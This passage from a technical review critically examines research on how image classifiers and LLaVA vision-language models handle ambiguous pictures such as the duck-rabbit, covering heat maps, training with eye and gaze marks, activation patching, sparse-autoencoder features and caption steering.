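All of these results are selected examples. Newen and colleagues do not report how many images they examined or how often a method failed, and they give no numerical measure of failure. Their annotations would make one fairly easy to calculate. A tester could draw a small circle around each animal's eye, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and add up the positive values of each heat map inside both circles. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sums for the first and second animal's maps, the score for an image is

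$$H=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1(R_1)}{a_1(R_1)+a_1(R_2)}+\frac{a_2(R_2)}{a_2(R_1)+a_2(R_2)}\right)$$

Identical maps always score 0.5, and maps that highlight only the correct head score 1. Suppose the map for "bear" has 30% of its total near the bear's eye and 20% near the rabbit's, while the map for "rabbit" has 25% near each. $H$ is then (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, so the maps barely depend on the label. Averaging $H$ over all images with well-separated eyes would show how common the problem is. A low average would still not prove the maps wrong, because a classifier may rely on fur or feathers instead of heads.

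### The training experiment

The second part of the case tests whether classifiers learn to recognise ambiguous animals better when they receive information about gaze and eyes, as they should if these concepts are useful. Newen and colleagues took five classifiers already trained on ImageNet, three ResNets and two VGGs, and trained them further on Ambivision, using three learning rates and up to 1,000 passes through the images.

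The team trained each classifier under four conditions, keeping the other settings the same: no marks, an arrow showing the gaze, a mark at the eye, and a mark at a random place. They counted an answer as correct if it named either animal, and they report the same results when they accepted only one.

The arrows and the eye marks both improved accuracy over unmarked images and random marks, with every classifier and learning rate. The eye mark did best, and a mark close to the eye was enough. Newen and colleagues put the gain at over 20% but do not specify whether they mean percentage points (such as a rise from 30% to 50%) or a relative gain (such as a rise from 30% to 36%). The accuracy axes of the plots in Newen's dissertation have no label above 60%, so even the best classifiers probably made many errors.

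The team also tried supplying the same information as numbers. They attached the eye and gaze coordinates to the classifier's output just before its final step and trained a small additional network on the combination. This produced no detectable gain. The paper describes the method with a formula adapted from the one LIME uses to fit its explanations. That formula doesn't specify how the classifier was trained, so anyone repeating this part would have to rely on the code.

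#### How strong the result is

The paper calls the gains significant but reports no statistical test and doesn't give the size of the test set. If the team held out a fifth of about 200 images, a gain of 20 percentage points would come from eight pictures. Suppose the marks corrected ten answers and spoiled two. If the marks had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this would be reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. All five classifiers improved, which makes an accident of training less likely. But if the team tested them all on the same images, their agreement doesn't show that the gain would extend to other images.

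A baseline for guessing is also missing. After training on Ambivision, a classifier can learn to give only the labels that occur there, so guesses could succeed more often than you would expect with up to 1,000 labels to choose from. If some animal appeared in 30% of the pictures, a classifier that always named it would score 30% when either answer counted as correct. This would not explain why the eye mark helped, but a high baseline would make the accuracy less impressive.

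### Whether the marks teach a concept or show where to look

Newen and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that eyes and gaze are useful concepts. A simpler explanation is that a mark at the eye also marks where the head is. The head is often the easiest part of an animal to recognise, and in these pictures it is surrounded by the body of another animal. Someone pointing to the head could help a person in the same way, without teaching them anything about eyes.

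Several results fit this explanation. The eye mark did better than the arrow, although the arrow starts at the eye and adds the direction. If direction were important, the arrow should have done at least as well. Newen and colleagues caution that they made sure only that eye and gaze together differed between the two animals in each picture, not that the animals looked in different directions. This could explain why the direction added little, but it also means that the experiment gives little support to gaze as a concept. An imprecise mark was enough, which also suggests that it worked by indicating the right area.

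The failure of the numerical coordinates is also consistent with this. The team had varied eye position and gaze within each class, so the coordinates should reveal almost nothing about which animal is present and would be useful mainly for finding the relevant part of the picture. By the final step, a classifier has usually combined information from the whole image, so it is too late to examine one area more closely. A mark drawn in the image is available from the start. The numerical version may also have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as poor settings.

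The next table lists the conditions that Newen and colleagues tested and three more that would help to separate the explanations.

| Information added | Result | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark at a random place | Lower accuracy than with the eye mark or arrow | Does any drawn mark help? |
| Mark at the eye | Highest accuracy | Does it help to show where the eye is? |
| Arrow from the eye | Better than no mark, worse than the eye mark | Does direction add anything? |
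| Coordinates as numbers | No detectable gain | Do the coordinates help without a mark? |
| Arrow from the eye in a false direction | Not tested | Does the direction have to be correct? |
| Mark on the head, away from the eye | Not tested | Is the eye special, or only the head? |
| Mark on another fixed part, such as the tail | Not tested | Is the head special, or would any part do? |

The random marks strengthen the experiment by ruling out the possibility that classifiers improved merely because drawn marks made the training images more varied. They don't rule out the pointer explanation, since a random mark does not consistently point to a useful part of the picture.

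The selection of images also favours the two cues. The team kept a picture only if eye and gaze together distinguished the animals, and then found that showing these cues helped. The result therefore cannot show how useful the cues are for ambiguous images in general, although the selection does not guarantee an improvement, because a classifier still has to learn to use the marks. The rejected pictures, in which both animals have the same eye and gaze, would be a good comparison. Marks on those pictures could still help a classifier find the head, but could not help it choose between the animals.

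#### Whether the test images had marks

The interpretation depends heavily on whether the test images were marked with arrows. Newen and colleagues write that they included arrows "in the training set". This could mean that only the training images had arrows, or "training set" could loosely refer to the whole dataset. Newen's dissertation repeats the phrase without clarifying it. The LIME example shows that the team gave the trained model at least one marked picture, but it could have come from either set.

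If the test images had marks, the classifier received help it would not have with a new picture, where somebody would first have to find the eye. Finding the eye is a large part of recognising a hidden animal. When only one of the two animals counts as correct, an arrow on that animal would also reveal the correct answer.

If the test images had no marks, the result would be much more interesting, because it would mean the classifiers had learned something from the marked pictures that helped them with unmarked ones, such as a tendency to rely on heads. But a classifier that comes to depend on a mark tends to do worse when the mark is missing. It therefore seems more likely that the test images had marks, though the published descriptions do not confirm this.

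### The missing human evidence

Newen and colleagues report no human ratings of their images, so it is unknown whether other viewers see both animals, which they notice first, or how long they take. In a simple study, researchers could ask people what they see, then name the second animal and ask whether they can find it.

The team did not test its claims about explanations on people either. According to the paper, one small addition can remove an image's ambiguity for people, and the heat maps do not help them understand which class the model chose. Both claims are plausible, but Newen herself criticises earlier work on explanation methods for using very small groups of participants or assuming that people will understand the results. Her dissertation includes a user study of a different explanation method, and a similar study would have suited Ambivision.

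The publicity for the work goes further than the paper. RC Trust's *Carina Newen reveals how optical illusions help explain and improve artificial intelligence* (2026), a news item from the research centre where she did her doctorate, states that AI struggles with ambiguous images in ways surprisingly similar to people. Nobody can make that comparison without human answers to the same images. The item also calls improved interpretability a key finding. The evidence for this is a few heat maps and PIP-Net boxes that the team judged to look more sensible when the classifiers were trained with arrows.

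### Versions, data and reuse

Newen and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 27 May 2025, and it seems not to have been revised since or published in a journal or conference. The dissertation, dated July 2025, lists it as still under review. Its chapter on Ambivision reports the same experiment and conclusions, and adds the example of a prompt that ChatGPT expanded. TU Dortmund accepted the dissertation in November 2025 and put it online in July 2026. The university's repository lists it as Newen (2026), *Uncertainly quantification for interpretable and reliable machine learning*, with "Uncertainly" a misprint for "Uncertainty". So far, it appears that nobody has published a review of the dataset and no other group has used it.

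The dataset is on Kaggle, and the code is on GitHub. The team describes four versions of the images: unmarked, with gaze arrows, with circled eyes, and with random marks. The eye and gaze annotations remain useful even if the marks worked only as pointers.

Another group could resolve much of the uncertainty by training a classifier on each of these four versions and testing it on all four, which gives sixteen combinations. If a classifier trained with eye marks also did better on unmarked test images, it would have learned something it could use without the marks. If the improvement disappeared, the marks had only been helping it locate the relevant part of the image.

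## Explaining a reading from inside the model

In the four-cell network from the Grad-CAM example, one feature responds to beaks and another to long ears. Both are active in the same two cells, so a map of locations can't separate "duck" from "rabbit", but switching off a feature can. Setting the beak feature to zero lowers the duck score from 6 to 0 and leaves the rabbit score at 3, so only the duck score depends on the beak feature.

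Two studies from 2026 apply this idea to the LLaVA family of models. Takatsuki and colleagues mostly examined the language model, and Agate examined the image encoder.

### How LLaVA gets from a picture to a word

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, which cuts a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 square patches and represents each patch as a vector, a list of numbers. In each of the encoder's 24 layers, a step called attention updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches, so the vector comes to describe more than that patch's own pixels. LLaVA takes the vectors from the second-to-last layer, and a small network called a projector converts them into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted vectors together with the question.

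Each layer of the language model adds two outputs to the vector at every position, one from attention, which moves information between positions, and one from a small network that processes each position separately. At the last position, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary. This gives each word a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability.

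The encoder never receives the question, so the duck-rabbit produces the same image vectors whether the question hints at a duck or a rabbit. Any effect of the hint must arise in the language model.

### Whether the model names one animal or two

Takatsuki and colleagues tested five LLaVA models on the *Harper's Weekly* duck-rabbit and on their 50 generated anagrams. All five favoured the duck when the *Harper's* drawing was upright, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. Rotating the control pictures, which show a duck and a rabbit side by side, did not cause this reversal.

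The red circle had similar effects in all five models, but these models share the same image encoder, so the five results are not independent. Two of the four models from other families, Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP, did not clearly show the same pattern.

Hints that gave a first letter changed the answer more than hints about meaning, such as "It's terrestrial." In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to 0.23–0.43 for the ambiguous anagrams, but only to 0.03–0.05 for pictures that showed only the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the letter "d" mostly led to words such as "deer" and "donkey". Adding "not" to the Easter hint did not reverse its effect, so the hint may work because the word "Easter" is associated with rabbits.

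To test whether the models named one animal or both, the team took the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and had another language model identify the animals in each. Continuations with more than one animal had 0 to 12% of the total probability for the ambiguous anagrams, depending on the LLaVA model, and 98 to 100% for the side-by-side pictures. The models could therefore list two animals, but usually named only one when both animals shared the same strokes. Telling them "There are two animals" weakened this tendency, most strongly in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, where the probability of continuations with more than one animal rose to 37 to 56%.

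When asked how many objects were in the image, the models nearly always answered "1" for an ambiguous animal and "2" for a side-by-side picture. The team then tried a drawing in which a raven and a bear share an outline, one as the figure and the other as its background. The next table compares the probability of counting one object with the probability of naming both animals.

| Model | Answers "1" to the counting question | Names both animals |
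|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 60% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 94% | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 84% | 0% |

Models with higher confidence that the drawing showed one object were less likely to name two animals, though the relationship was imperfect and based on a single drawing. The relationship suggests that a model names one animal because it represents the drawing as one object. The team later tested this explanation by changing the model's internal activity.

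### Where "bird" and "rabbit" compete

The final vector is a sum of what each part of the language model has added, so a word's logit can be split in the same way. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. If part $j$ added the vector $c_j$ and the stored vector for word $w$ is $u_w$, then, apart from a final rescaling,

$$\text{logit}(w)=u_w\cdot\sum_j c_j=\sum_j u_w\cdot c_j$$

If one attention step adds 0.9 to the logit of "bird" (LLaVA's usual word for the duck) and 0.4 to the logit of "rabbit", it raises "bird" relative to "rabbit" by 0.5. This method counts only direct contributions to the logits, so it misses any effect a part of the model has by changing what later layers do.

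In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logits of "bird" and "rabbit" rose sharply from about layer 20 of the language model and stayed in competition until the end. Attention contributed strongly between layers 20 and 26, mostly from the image patches. The attention heads that most favoured "bird" attended to different parts of the drawing from those that most favoured "rabbit".

Takatsuki and colleagues also compared each patch's vector with the stored word vectors at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. They labelled a patch "bird" or "rabbit" if that word's probability exceeded 0.1 in any layer. The bird patches and rabbit patches were in different places, which roughly matched the areas the attention heads attended to. In this model, a map of image locations can therefore distinguish the two readings of the duck-rabbit if it shows what each patch represents. Newen and colleagues' argument that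 both animals use the same pixels does not rule this out.

However, a patch labelled "rabbit" may not contain the strokes that suggested a rabbit, because attention has already mixed information from across the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found features in a similar CLIP encoder that were most active far from the part of the picture that triggered them. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had triggered it. At layer 22, about 14% of the 100 features they inspected behaved this way.

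To test whether LLaVA used the labelled patches, Takatsuki and colleagues set their vectors to zero. Doing this to the patches for one animal lowered the probability of that animal's name almost to zero, which is much stronger evidence than the map alone. But a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives, and the team reports no comparison with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen patches. They also don't report whether the other animal's probability stayed high, which would show that the effect was specific.

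### How rotations and hints change the answer

When the picture was rotated or the red circle was added, the difference between the numbers of bird and rabbit patches broadly followed the difference between the bird and rabbit logits. This suggests that changes to the picture affect the model's reading by shifting the balance of evidence in the patches, but it is only a correlation. The patch labels also come from inside the language model, so they don't show how much of that balance the encoder had already set.

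To study the hints, the team used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on the same picture with the hint "It starts with 'd'" and again with the uninformative "It starts with 'x'". They then replaced activity in the first run with the corresponding activity from the second, one layer and position at a time. If a replacement removed the hint's effect, the original activity must have carried the hint's information. This information moved from the hint to the last position mainly between layers 15 and 20.

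The hint seems to act mostly on the text side, without changing what evidence the model takes from the picture. Attention works by comparing a query from one position with a key from another, so a hint about ducks might alter the queries to give more weight to patches with duck evidence. The team had expected this kind of change, but replacing the queries accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect.

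This may also explain why hints fail on pictures of a single animal. Suppose that a hint adds 3 to the logit of "rabbit", which multiplies the odds of "rabbit" against "bird" by about 20. For an ambiguous picture with odds of 1 to 10, the hint makes "rabbit" about twice as probable as "bird". For a picture of a duck with odds of 1 to 10,000, the odds rise only to about 1 to 500. A hint can therefore fail on such pictures even if it adds the same amount to the logit for every picture.

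### Why the model stops at one animal

Takatsuki and colleagues used patching again to test the link with counting. One patch at a time, they replaced the vector in an ambiguous picture with the vector from the corresponding place in a side-by-side picture. They measured whether each replacement favoured "2" over "1" in the counting question, and "and" over a full stop after the first animal's name.

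A few patches had a large effect on both the count and the word "and", and most of these were not the patches labelled "bird" or "rabbit". The two effects were associated in all five LLaVA models, although in Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B some patches affected "and" without changing the count much.

The experiment shows that some of the same image information affects both answers, but not that the model names one animal because it has counted one object. A patch from a picture with two animals may carry the information that a second animal is present, and the model could use that separately to count and to continue its list.

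### Splitting the encoder's activity into features

Agate looked for the two readings one stage earlier, in the CLIP layer that LLaVA reads, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each patch's vector $h$ from a large stock of directions $d_k$:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in that patch. The autoencoder had 65,536 features but could use only 32 for each patch. This limit is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing, so that "duck" and "rabbit" features can be active on the same strokes and still be told apart. After training on patches from 200,000 ordinary images, the autoencoder accounted for 93% of the variation in new patches.

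The features have no labels, so Agate identified them using control images that show only one reading. For each of the six groups of ambiguous images, Agate kept the 15 features for each reading that best separated the controls for that reading from the controls for the other. Each feature's score was the probability that a randomly chosen control for its reading activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen control for the other reading. Features had to score at least 0.85, and the median score was about 0.997 or higher in every group.

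An early version of this search mishandled tied values, an error others could easily repeat. Most features are exactly zero for most pictures, and the software ranked ties by their order in the file. All the pictures of one reading came first, so thousands of inactive features appeared to favour the other reading. For the duck-rabbit, the search returned 208 candidates for one animal and 9,848 for the other. Giving tied values their average rank removed the error.

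The corrected features clearly separate the two sets of controls. But most of the duck-rabbit controls were pond and field scenes, so features for water and grass could separate them just as well.

### Whether both readings are active

Agate averaged the activity of the 15 features for each reading and counted a reading as active if the average exceeded a threshold. By this test, both readings were active in 50 of 69 ambiguous images.

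The problem is the threshold for the rabbit features, which was their median activity on pictures of ducks, so half of the duck pictures exceed it. An ordinary picture of a duck would also nearly always pass the test for "duck", so it would count as showing both readings about half the time. The next table compares Agate's results with the number expected if every image had only one reading and behaved like the controls.

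| Group | Both readings active | Expected with only one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 7 |
| Young-old woman | 7 of 8 | 4 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 7.5 |
| Faces and vase | 7 of 16 | 8 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| Total | 50 of 69 | 34.5 |

If the 69 images were independent, a total of 50 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But many of them are variants of the same drawing. Some property of the duck-rabbit, such as being a line drawing on white paper, might slightly activate the rabbit features and push all 12 versions over the threshold. In that case, the data are closer to six observations than to 69, and two of the six groups fall below the expected number.

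The results for the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and the young-old woman are still suggestive. A stricter threshold, which only 5% of pictures of the opposite reading exceed, would make them much easier to interpret. Testing plain line drawings of a duck would also help. If the rabbit features were active there too, the drawing style would explain the result. Agate acknowledges that it lacks comparisons with random features and shuffled labels.

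### Steering the captions

Agate then tried to change the model's captions by steering, which adds a chosen direction to the internal activity. For "rabbit", the direction was the average of the directions of the 15 rabbit features:

$$h'=h+\alpha v,\qquad v=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}d_k$$

Agate added this to every patch at six strengths $\alpha$ and generated one caption per image at each strength. A caption failed the fluency check if its wording was more than 1.2 times as improbable as that of the unsteered caption.

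| Steering strength | Captions that said "rabbit" | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 12 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 of 12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 of 12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 of 12 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 4 of 12 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 4 of 12 | 1.06 |

Agate reports this as a flip rate of 33%, but two captions already said "rabbit" at the weakest setting. Without steering, 91.7% of captions said "duck", so at most one in 12 said "rabbit". The strongest steering therefore produced at least three more "rabbit" captions than no steering, and two more than the weakest setting. If steering had no effect and the captions were independent, a split as uneven as one against four would occur about one time in six. Collecting several captions per image would give a much clearer answer. So would steering with a random direction of the same length, because if that also produced "rabbit" captions, the rabbit features would not be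 the reason.

For the hidden faces, steering towards one reading raised its share of captions from 30% without steering to 60% at the greatest strength. Steering towards the other reading gave it a share of 50%, the same as without steering. With only ten images, the increase amounts to three captions.

For the young-old woman, no caption named either reading at any steering strength. Agate concludes that the encoder represents both readings but the language model will not commit to one. That may be true, but the question was not about the woman's age, so "a woman" was a complete answer. The steering direction may also represent something other than age. At the greatest strength, the caption mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a feather-like hair accessory, which suggests that steering reached the language model but changed other details.

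Agate could test these explanations by steering while asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" If the answers changed, the encoder's features would affect the choice after all. The paper also describes this group both as having evenly split answers to such questions and as leaning one way. In the earlier test, only the Necker cubes got evenly split answers, and Agate did not steer those.

### Whether the features beat random ones

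An autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without finding features that the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, the type Agate used, recovered 43%. So Agate's 93% reconstruction figure is not evidence that the autoencoder found the features the model uses.

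The same team trained autoencoders on language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. In the version that did best, directions could move up to 37 degrees from a random start, so they were not fully random. This version scored 0.88 for how well a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training, and it worked as well for editing the model's answers. With completely fixed random directions, editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Ordinary training therefore improves on random features, but by less than one might expect from the usual scores.

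Li (2026) reports a more favourable result for image encoders in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder. Li then removed each feature in a pair from the encoder's activity and compared the effects on the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first effect.

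Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. When the second autoencoder had fixed random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. This is a weak control, because a random direction will rarely lie close to a learned one. But a feature that reappears when training starts from different values can't be just a product of its starting values. The scores used by Korznikov and colleagues don't test for this. The many failed pairs matter for Agate, who trained only one autoencoder. A second one might yield different duck and rabbit features that affect the captions differently.

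A tester also can't rely on a standard score to choose good features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. All reconstructed at least 89% of the variation, but descriptions of their features predicted where the features were active only moderately well, with an average correlation of at most 0.43. Most interpretability measures did not agree with one another. The study has no random-feature baseline, so it can't show how much of that 0.43 depends on learned features.

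The most useful check for ambiguous images would be to repeat Agate's whole procedure, including the choice of the 15 best features, with random directions on the same CLIP layer. If random directions also appeared to find both readings in about 50 of 69 images, Agate's result would come from the selection and the threshold.

### Where the model makes the choice

Both studies conclude that evidence for both readings reaches the language model, which then settles on one. Takatsuki and colleagues have the better evidence, because their controls matched the ambiguous pictures in style and they could trace the competition between readings to particular layers. Agate's conclusion depends partly on the failure of steering to change the captions, which could have several causes. The two studies are not fully independent, since Agate's model is one of the five that Takatsuki and colleagues tested.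 AmbiBench's intervention on attention heads in a different model is at least compatible with models having usable evidence that doesn't appear in their answers.

The language model is responsible for the effect of the question, because the encoder doesn't receive the question. The encoder does seem to influence which reading is stronger and whether the model treats the picture as one object or two. Rotating the picture changes the evidence that the encoder passes on, and replacing a single patch vector can make the model more likely to continue with a second animal. The language model then turns the encoder's evidence into a single word.

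A map shows where information is present or where a method assigns importance, but not what would happen if that information changed. An intervention keeps the picture fixed and changes one part of the model's activity, so any change in the answer must come from that part. In the counting experiment, the logit lens found patches that seemed to represent "2", but replacing most of them hardly affected the count. A map of those patches would have highlighted places that had little effect on the answer.
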